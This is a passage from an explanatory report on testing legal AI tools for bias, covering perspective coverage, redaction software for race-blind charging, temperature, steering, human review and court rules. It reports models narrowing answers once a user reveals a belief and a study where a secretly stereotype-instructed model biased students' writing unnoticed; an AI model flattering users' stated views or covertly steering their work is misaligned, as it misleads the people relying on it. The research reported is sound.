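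A general similarity measure may not detect perspectives that a draft leaves out. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries could suppress minority opinions while remaining similar in meaning. A tester therefore has to check for each perspective individually.

Models also tend to repeat the same few perspectives. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by five models with reviews written by humans. Depending on the model and settings, the models' reviews covered between 28% and 52% of the perspectives that the researchers had found in human reviews, while a comparison set of human reviews covered 98%. The models' reviews mentioned varied aspects of the books but often fell into only one or two overall perspectives. Pleadings are very different from book reviews,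 since they follow set forms and should resemble one another to some extent. But if legal drafts were as uniform as the models' reviews, a court could hear the same defence from every tenant whose lawyer used the same tool.

Models can cover a perspective much better when the prompt asks for it. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that current models could summarise a given political perspective with strong coverage. A model may therefore leave a perspective out of an open-ended answer even though it is able to write about it. A tester can check this by running each case twice, once with an ordinary request and once with a question about the missing perspective. If the model explains the repairs defence well only when asked about it, a lawyer can ask a follow-up question, but a tenant who has never heard of the defence won't know to ask.

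### Who decides what belongs on the list

A coverage score depends on the list of viewpoints, which people can reasonably disagree about. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them relevant and how the researchers handled disagreement among those judges. For the mine, a provincial lawyer might list only one Indigenous perspective. If the First Nation's elected council supports the mine but its hereditary chiefs oppose it, a memo that reports only the council's position would still get a full score under that list.

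The meaning of "minority" is open to dispute. The study of opinion summaries identified minority opinions in two ways: by asking people whether their views differed from those of most Americans, and by using software to find unusual statements. The two sets overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority had written only that more data on tariffs was needed, which many others had also said. Another made a rare argument linking tariffs to conversations about race, but didn't feel in the minority. The summaries represented both sets less well than other opinions, so a tester who used only one definition would have missed most of the people affected.

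If a statute requires a court to consider something, such as a child's wishes, it belongs on the list whatever the panel thinks. The tester should record where each item came from and calculate coverage separately for items from statutes, from filings and from people affected. A single score would hide the difference if a model did well on arguments that lawyers already make but badly on interests that only tenants mention.

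Arguments that few clients can afford to pursue seldom appear in real filings, so checking a draft against a list drawn only from filings would usually miss their absence. Having a language model write the list doesn't solve this problem. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which tests the use of models to raise missing perspectives in group discussions, notes that models tend to be worse at representing minority views and risk caricaturing the groups concerned. A model's suggestions may still be useful if people from those groups check them.

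Two panels working separately can give a rough idea of how much the list is missing. Suppose that one panel lists 12 perspectives and the other lists 10, with six in common. Together they have found 16. The second panel found half of the first panel's items, so if it was equally good at finding the rest, its 10 items are half of the total. The estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

which leaves about four that neither panel found. The estimate assumes that the panels work independently and that all perspectives are equally easy to think of. Two panels of lawyers with the same training will tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. A panel of lawyers and a panel of tenants would make a better pair.

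Another option is to compare models' texts directly with individual human texts, without a list of categories chosen in advance, as *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) does. This could reveal a kind of argument that neither panel had considered, but it still depends on which human texts are chosen and can only find arguments that someone has written down.

### One-sided documents

The list of perspectives a draft should include depends on the document's purpose. A neutral memo or a summary for a judge should include every party's arguments. A defence lawyer's brief is supposed to be one-sided, so it shouldn't be marked down for failing to argue that the client is guilty. A brief should include the arguments that help the client and the opposing points it has to answer. In most US states, lawyers must also tell the court about binding precedent directly against them if the other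 side hasn't cited it, so that precedent belongs on the list too.

A tester can check whether a tool favours one side by asking it to represent each side in turn, using the same files. Suppose the drafts for landlords include 80% of the arguments available to landlords, and the drafts for tenants include 50% of those available to tenants. Each draft argues for its own client, as it should, but the tool serves landlords better. Landlords' arguments may simply be easier to make, so comparing the drafts with briefs written by people for both sides would show how much of the gap is specific to the model.

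Advocates can also get one-sided answers when they need balanced ones. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with what people wrote in real discussions, and found that the answers covered fewer views once the user revealed a belief. A lawyer who tells a model that the client is innocent and then asks for the weak points in the case may get too few of them. The tester can ask for the same assessment three times, as the claimant's lawyer, as the defendant's lawyer and without stating a side, and score all three answers against the full list.

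### Equal space and fair coverage

Word counts are easy to check, but equal counts are weak evidence that a draft covers both sides equally. A custody memo could spend 300 words on each parent and include all four of the father's main arguments but only one of the mother's five.

Unequal space can also be fair if one side has more to argue or the law is clearly against the other. In one example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, participants held six distinct views on gun control. An answer that represented two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would cover 33% of the views, or 66% if each view were weighted by the number of people who held it. Both figures are correct, but weighting by popularity makes little sense in most legal cases, because a small religious group can have a right that most people have never heard of. A tester who wants weights should base them on how much each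 argument could affect the result, and set them before reading the drafts.

A neutral tone is weak evidence of good coverage. In the same study, the models that other research had rated as more politically neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. Still, a bland answer can avoid offending anyone by leaving out every contested argument.

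*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) warns against treating fringe or harmful positions as just another view to represent. For example, American courts have repeatedly rejected the claim that wages aren't taxable income, and they can fine people who raise it. A tax memo for a client should mention the argument only to warn against it. Presenting it as a serious option would make the draft seem more diverse but make its advice worse.

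## Reducing the bias through prompts, masking and human review

Users of a legal tool can try to reduce its bias by adding instructions to the prompt, hiding people's identities from the model, changing the temperature or having a person check each document. Developers can also change the model itself. Some of these remedies make a bias harder to detect without reducing it, so testers have to repeat the test that found the bias, and sometimes have to redesign that test first.

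### Fairness instructions in the prompt

An instruction to treat all defendants equally is only part of the model's input. It changes how likely each answer is, but it does not remove the associations the model has learned. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, prompts containing general legal principles narrowed the sentencing gap between heterosexual and LGBTQ defendants but did not close it.

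A partial reduction could shrink a six-month gap to five months or to one, so anyone relying on such a prompt needs the figures for their own tool. The gap can also shrink for reasons unrelated to fairness. Suppose a model recommends 60 months for heterosexual defendants and 54 for LGBTQ defendants, and with the prompt it recommends 40 and 36. The gap has fallen from six months to four, but only because the model has become more lenient towards everyone, and heterosexual defendants still get sentences 11% longer.

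Measuring the change also takes much more data than finding the gap. The tester is now estimating

effect of the prompt = (gap with the new prompt) − (gap with the old prompt),

and both gaps are uncertain. If the original test had just enough matched pairs to detect the gap, confirming that a prompt halved it takes about eight times as many pairs under each prompt. The change is half as large, which multiplies the number by four, and the uncertainty in the second gap doubles it again. Running the same cases under both prompts can lower the total.

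Adding advice to the prompt did little to reduce errors caused by the order of the evidence. Bessis and colleagues measured how much higher a model rated guilt on a ten-point scale when the incriminating evidence came last. With ordinary instructions, the difference was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The table shows how three added instructions changed this difference.

| Added instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
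|---|---|---|
| Act as an impartial legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Take time and reason carefully | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Be ready to justify the rating | −0.16 | +0.39 |

Only the −0.32 and the +0.39 are statistically significant, and both remain so after a Holm correction for the six comparisons. Asking for a justification roughly doubled the error in GPT-5.2 but had no clear effect on GPT-4o. All the prompts required a bare number as the answer, so a model told to reason carefully could not write out its reasoning. Asking for a written analysis before the rating might work better, but Bessis and colleagues did not test that.

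A prompt that improves one model's results can worsen its successor's, so the matched test needs repeating whenever the prompt or the model changes. The test should present the evidence in both orders, since an instruction aimed at one kind of error can make another worse.

### Removing labels but keeping names

Masking means deleting or replacing the details that reveal a person's group before the model processes the file. If nothing in the file indicates a defendant's race, the model's output can't depend on it.

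Masking achieves less when it removes only the most obvious sign of a person's gender. David Rozado, in a study for the Manhattan Institute, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in situations such as custody disputes and asylum applications. When being chosen was an advantage, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. After he deleted the line stating each person's gender but kept their names, they still picked her 54.1% of the time, so the deletion removed only about a third of the excess over 50%.

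In a similar test of ethnicity, the models chose White candidates slightly less often than others. This gap disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity line but kept the names. The gap was extremely small, so its disappearance is weak evidence that masking works. Language models also wrote all the documents, which probably contained fewer clues to identity than real witness statements do.

Masking can't correct errors unrelated to identity. In the gender test, the models picked the first person listed 57.2% of the time, a slightly stronger preference than the one they showed for women. Rozado recommends averaging several runs with the order shuffled and continuing to monitor outcomes by group after masking.

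### Software that hides race from prosecutors

California uses language models to hide race from prosecutors. Under a law passed in 2022, prosecutors must first decide whether to charge someone by reading a police narrative with names, race, ethnicity and skin colour removed. As *Justice without Sight?* explains, the prosecutor then reads the full file and has to record any change of decision. The California Department of Justice (2024) requires a redaction method that can "reasonably ensure correct redaction". It also asks offices to take particular care with routine cases, because research suggests that implicit bias is most likely when prosecutors make many quick decisions.

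Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, the redaction software they developed. Twenty-nine of California's 58 counties reported using it, and prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The software converts a police report to text, and GPT-4.1 finds the narrative. In a separate step, GPT-4.1 replaces identifying details with placeholders that stay the same throughout the case, such as "Victim 3". It also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour, though the law doesn't require their removal.

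A language model could alter the facts while redacting a narrative, so the software compares the model's output with the original. It rejects the output if more than 10% of the characters have changed, not counting the placeholders. That limit would still allow 500 changed characters in a narrative of 5,000, enough to rewrite an important sentence. Walia and colleagues found that stricter limits rejected too many harmless changes, such as "an" becoming "a" before a placeholder.

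They used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to check 1,067 narratives and corrected its findings with a sample of human labels. The table shows, for each kind of detail, the share of narratives that contained at least one.

| Version of the narrative | Name | Race or ethnicity | Physical description | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 97.8% |
| After the first version of bc2 | 11.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 21.6% |
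| After the current version | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

Overall, 3.3% of the redacted narratives still contained something that the law requires the software to remove. The first version had missed passages in foreign languages and abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. Walia and colleagues corrected these faults but measured the improvement on the same narratives, which they acknowledge may make the new figures somewhat too good. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of reports, possibly because they check less thoroughly.

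General-purpose privacy software did much worse. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of the narratives, and Microsoft's Presidio did so in 71.3%. A law firm that plans to mask its files with such software should first test it on a sample of the firm's own documents and count the names it misses.

### What dialect, place and life history still reveal

A file can indicate someone's race even after perfect redaction. To measure this, Walia and colleagues used 1,445 reports, each about one arrested person whose race was known. Grok 4.3 scored the clues in each report, including addresses, speech, clothing, cars, religion, jobs, schooling and criminal history. A statistical model then used those scores to predict whether the person was non-White.

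They measured the predictions with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen non-White person's report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen White person's report from the same county. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions the law requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's extra redactions | 0.627 |
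| Only the county, the type of offence and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

The last row is a floor, because prosecutors always know their own county and have to know the alleged crime. With only the redactions the law requires, the value is 0.173 above that floor. bc2's extra redactions reduce this gap by 0.075, or about 43%. Most of the improvement presumably comes from hiding locations, which the law allows prosecutors to see.

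These figures assume perfect redaction, because Walia and colleagues removed clues from the statistical model instead of giving it redacted reports. The margins of error for the law's redactions and bc2's overlap slightly. A prosecutor who has worked in a county for 20 years may also recognise clues that Grok does not, or miss some that it finds.

Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose that 40% of the people arrested in a county are Black, so the odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. If a certain neighbourhood is twice as common in reports about Black people, and a certain way of speaking is four times as common, the odds become

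0.67 × 2 × 4 ≈ 5.3,

which is a probability of about 84%. A name that is ten times as common among Black people would raise it to 98%. Masking the name therefore removes the strongest clue but leaves a fairly confident guess. (The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. Real ones often overlap, which makes the combined evidence weaker.)

Walia and colleagues leave quotations in African American English unchanged, because a prosecutor needs to know exactly what a victim said. A legal tool that translated every statement into standard English could likewise lose a fact that affects the claim, as in the earlier overtime example.

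### Whether masking changes decisions

Hiding race reduces discrimination only if race was affecting the decision. Walia and colleagues describe the evidence on charging decisions as mixed. *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?* examined US grand juries, groups of citizens who decide whether to prosecute serious crimes. The jurors saw defendants' names but not their race. Several tests found no discrimination against defendants with distinctively Black names, so hiding the names would probably have changed little.

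A randomised trial can show whether race-blind charging changes outcomes. The registration of *Blind Justice* describes such a trial, planned for the first half of 2025. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently finished one, but did not give its results. The evidence so far concerns what prosecutors can see and does not measure any effect on whom they charge.

People may also replace the masked details with assumptions. If most of those arrested in a county are Black, a prosecutor reading a redacted report may picture a Black suspect every time. Walia and colleagues suggest that this could penalise everyone equally. A matched test would then show no difference between groups, although the decisions might be harsher than they should be.

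Masking also cannot undo bias that entered the file earlier. Lu and Mungan (2026), in *Contagious Discrimination*, argue that biased policing, charging and sentencing can reinforce one another even when courtrooms are race-blind. If the police stop Black drivers more often, for instance, a Black defendant may have a longer record than a White defendant who behaved in the same way. A model that reads the record without his name will still recommend a longer sentence.

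### When the law needs the hidden fact

Some cases can't be assessed without the person's identity. A model can't assess a claim of racial discrimination if the file omits the race of the people involved. California lets prosecutors' offices exclude hate crimes from race-blind review for a similar reason. In US foster-care cases, courts have to ask whether a child is Native American, because federal law may give the child's tribe a role in the case.

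A physical description can also help an innocent suspect. If a witness described a White man and the police arrested a Black man, redacting both descriptions would hide the best argument against charging him. California's second review, with the full file, gives the prosecutor a chance to notice the mismatch. A legal tool can follow the same design by making one recommendation from the masked file and another from the full file, then having a lawyer review any difference between them.

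After adding masking, a tester can count the details the mask missed and test whether a separate model can predict each person's identity from the remaining text. The matched test then has to vary clues that the mask doesn't remove, such as dialect or schooling. A coverage test on the same files will show whether masking has removed facts that a party needs.

### Why a higher temperature can look like a cure

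Hu and colleagues compared 12 models at temperatures of zero and one. At one, the models were much less consistent, but fewer personal attributes had a statistically significant effect on their sentences. This could tempt a developer to fix a biased tool by making its output more random.

A significance test compares an effect with its standard error, which grows with random variation. Suppose that a model gives women three extra months on average in 400 matched pairs. At temperature zero, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 months, so the standard error is 10/√400 = 0.5 months, and the effect is six times as large. At temperature one, the standard deviation rises to 40 months and the standard error to two. Women still get three extra months on average, but the effect is now only 1.5 times its standard error, which isn't significant.

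Hu and colleagues recognise that randomness may mask bias in this way, but they also say in their conclusion that it may reduce bias. Both can be true for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model's score for prison minus its score for probation is 0.5 for a woman and −0.5 for a man in a close case, and 4 for the woman and 3 for the man in a case where prison is the obvious answer. Under the temperature formula given earlier, the woman's chance of prison exceeds the man's by the following amounts.

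| Temperature | Close case | Obvious case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 46 points | 0.2 points |
| 1 | 24 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 12 points | 6 points |

Raising the temperature narrows the gap between men and women in the close case but creates one in the obvious case. It also makes the outcomes more random. At a temperature of two, the outcome in the close case is nearly random, with a 56% chance of prison for the woman and 44% for the man. In the obvious case, the model gives probation to 12% of the women and 18% of the men for no reason connected to the facts.

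Changing the temperature can also leave a bias almost unchanged. In the evidence-order experiment by Bessis and colleagues, average ratings at temperatures of 1 and 0.2 correlated at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. A tester comparing two temperatures should run each version of a case many times at both, average the answers, and compare the size of the effects. Counting significant results instead would make the noisier setting look less biased, because noise makes effects harder to detect.

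### Retraining the model or adjusting its internal state

A developer can retrain a model on pairs of cases that differ only in identity and have the same correct answer. This weakens the link between identity and outcome for the cues in those pairs, but perhaps not for other cues. For example, a model retrained on swapped names may still respond to dialect. Retraining can also add bias. The Manhattan Institute report warns that developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones, which can pass on the older models' preferences.

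Another method, activation steering, changes the numbers that a model computes while it reads and writes, without retraining it. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) tried it on GPT-2 Large, a small and very old model, with general biased and neutral sentences instead of legal tasks. The study recorded the model's internal numbers, called activations, for each sentence. At each layer of the model, it trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the sentence was biased. After choosing a layer where the probe worked well, it calculated a steering vector,

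v = (average activations for neutral sentences) − (average activations for biased sentences),

and added a multiple of it while the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + αv.

With only two numbers, the neutral average might be (1, 2) and the biased average (3, 2), so v is (−2, 0). If α is 0.5, activations of (3, 5) become (2, 5). The first number moves towards the neutral average, and the second stays the same because the two sets of sentences don't differ on it. A real model has thousands of such numbers, and a large α can disturb some that it uses for other purposes.

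Steering of this kind probably wouldn't correct sentencing bias, because the vector represents the difference between biased and neutral wording, and a model can recommend unequal sentences in neutral words. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about bias, but not that the model uses that information to determine the length of a sentence. In a discrimination claim, steering might also soften the offensive remark that the claimant has to quote. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

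There is little evidence from legal tasks. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* reports that adding AI agents in the role of lawyers reduces a model's bias towards guilty verdicts. This method changes the procedure around the model and addresses harshness towards defendants in general, so a tool could return fewer guilty verdicts overall and still return them more often for one group than for others.

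A changed model is in effect a new product, so the tester has to repeat every test, including those for accuracy and coverage. The test cases also have to be new, because a model trained on the old ones could produce a perfect result that doesn't carry over to other cases.

### Whether human writers filter out a model's bias

Law firms, including those described earlier that built their own tools, usually rely on a lawyer to correct what the model drafts. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people remove a model's bias when they write with its help. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns.

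Some students wrote without AI, and others had to consult Llama 3.3 at least three times. The researchers had secretly instructed one group's model to follow gender stereotypes. They had told another group's model to consider only the person's experience and skills. Software then measured the share of "agentic" sentences, which describe someone as independent, goal-directed or successful. The researchers also checked whether more than 60% of US workers in the recommended job share the person's gender.

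| Help with the essay | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women | Jobs that matched the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral model | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased model | 72% | 48% | 71% |

Students who used the biased model described women as less agentic and recommended more stereotyped jobs. None of the 83 students who used either model reported noticing anything unusual. Students who used the biased model felt slightly less influenced by it than students who used the neutral model felt by theirs.

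Hossain and colleagues say that the biased model produced a larger gender gap in agentic language than writing without AI, about 24 points compared with 12. The difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so it could be due to chance. However, the essays about women were significantly less agentic with the biased model than in either of the other groups, and stereotyped jobs were significantly more common than in both.

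The neutral model's low score for stereotyped jobs offers limited reassurance, because a typically male job for a woman counts as a mismatch and lowers the score. Students who used the model recommended typically male jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. The instruction to ignore gender may have produced equal treatment mainly by leading students to recommend typically male jobs for both.

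An earlier experiment, by Wambsganss and colleagues in 2023, found no such transfer. Students wrote peer reviews with German-language suggestions from a model, and their text had no significant gender bias. Hossain and colleagues point out that the model's suggestions had no measurable bias either. The result therefore doesn't show that people filter bias out.

The new experiment also differs from legal practice. Its biased model followed explicit instructions to stereotype, which probably made its bias much stronger than that of an ordinary product. The students were writing rather than reviewing, and nobody had asked them to look for bias. A trained lawyer with a checklist might catch more, but a lawyer with no particular reason to suspect a draft is in much the same position as the students.

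### Testing the reviewers

A reviewer normally sees only one version of a case, so a firm can also show them what the model recommends when the person's identity is changed and the rest of the case stays the same. Alternatively, the firm can test the tool separately and warn reviewers about the errors it tends to make.

Firms can measure how well their reviewers catch bias by planting known problems in drafts. If a lawyer removes 12 of 20 planted stereotypes, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 81%. The planted problems should include missing defences as well as offensive phrases.

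The matched test should then use the final documents instead of the model's first drafts. As in a study of judges, the firm should randomly assign a different lawyer to each version of a case. If the gap is smaller in the final documents than in the drafts, the review is helping.

### When judges overrule a risk score

People can also add bias to a recommendation. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny in Virginia. The judges received scores that estimated each offender's risk of committing another crime. The tools that produced these scores are not large language models. They also recommend alternatives to jail, such as probation, for low-risk offenders.

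The tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. They also reduced the difference in how judges treated men and women. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges rejected the advice more often for Black offenders. Compared with similar White offenders, Black offenders were 6% less likely to get an alternative, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

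In the study, Yi-Jen Ho also found that 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation against jail, compared with 25.7% when the judge jailed the person anyway. He concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending. That may be true, but judges may also have jailed people who seemed more dangerous for reasons the score didn't include. Those people might have reoffended more often even if they had not been jailed.

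Unrecorded facts could also explain part of the racial gap. An audit of the tool's recommendations alone would still have missed the gap, because it arose in how judges responded to them. A court or firm that uses a language model should therefore record each recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any change, then compare how often people overrule the model for each group. Ho suggests that judges pause and reconsider when they depart from the advice.

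### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, even when others operate them on its behalf. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk. Purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments, generally are not.

Companies that provide high-risk systems have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. A court that uses such a system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers also have to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. An amendment known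 as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

A lawyer's drafting or prediction tool usually falls outside the judicial category, because the lawyer is neither a judicial authority nor acting for one. The same model could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it to assess a claim but not when the claimant's lawyer does. Lawyers still have to follow discrimination law, data protection law and their professional rules. The Act may also cover a lawyer who serves as an arbitrator.

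In Brazil, Resolution 615 of 2025 from the National Council of Justice requires courts to take preventive measures against discriminatory bias, including continuous validation and the auditing or monitoring of AI systems throughout their use. A court that finds such bias must take corrective measures, which can include suspending the system. If it can't eliminate the bias, it must stop using the system. The resolution does not cover private lawyers.

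California's 2025 court rule 10.430 requires any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must forbid using AI to discriminate unlawfully and require users to take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content. A content audit can find such content but miss unequal outcomes. The ban on discrimination covers those outcomes too, but a court needs something like a matched test to know whether it is complying. The rule doesn't govern how judges decide cases, which California addresses in a separate advisory standard.

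The State Bar of California, in guidance on generative AI first issued in 2023, tells lawyers to learn about the biases of these systems and to have ways of identifying, reporting and addressing them. The guidance doesn't prescribe a particular test or an acceptable level of bias, and neither do the EU, Brazilian and California court rules. They leave the choice of method largely to the people who use or supply the tool.

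California's race-blind charging rules show the danger of testing only for compliance. The state suggested that offices check their redaction software on a representative set of documents and keep monitoring it. Software could pass that check and still leave the neighbourhood in every report, because the law doesn't require anyone to remove it. Walia and colleagues found the problem by also testing how well the remaining text predicted race, and recommend that the state add locations to the list of details to redact.
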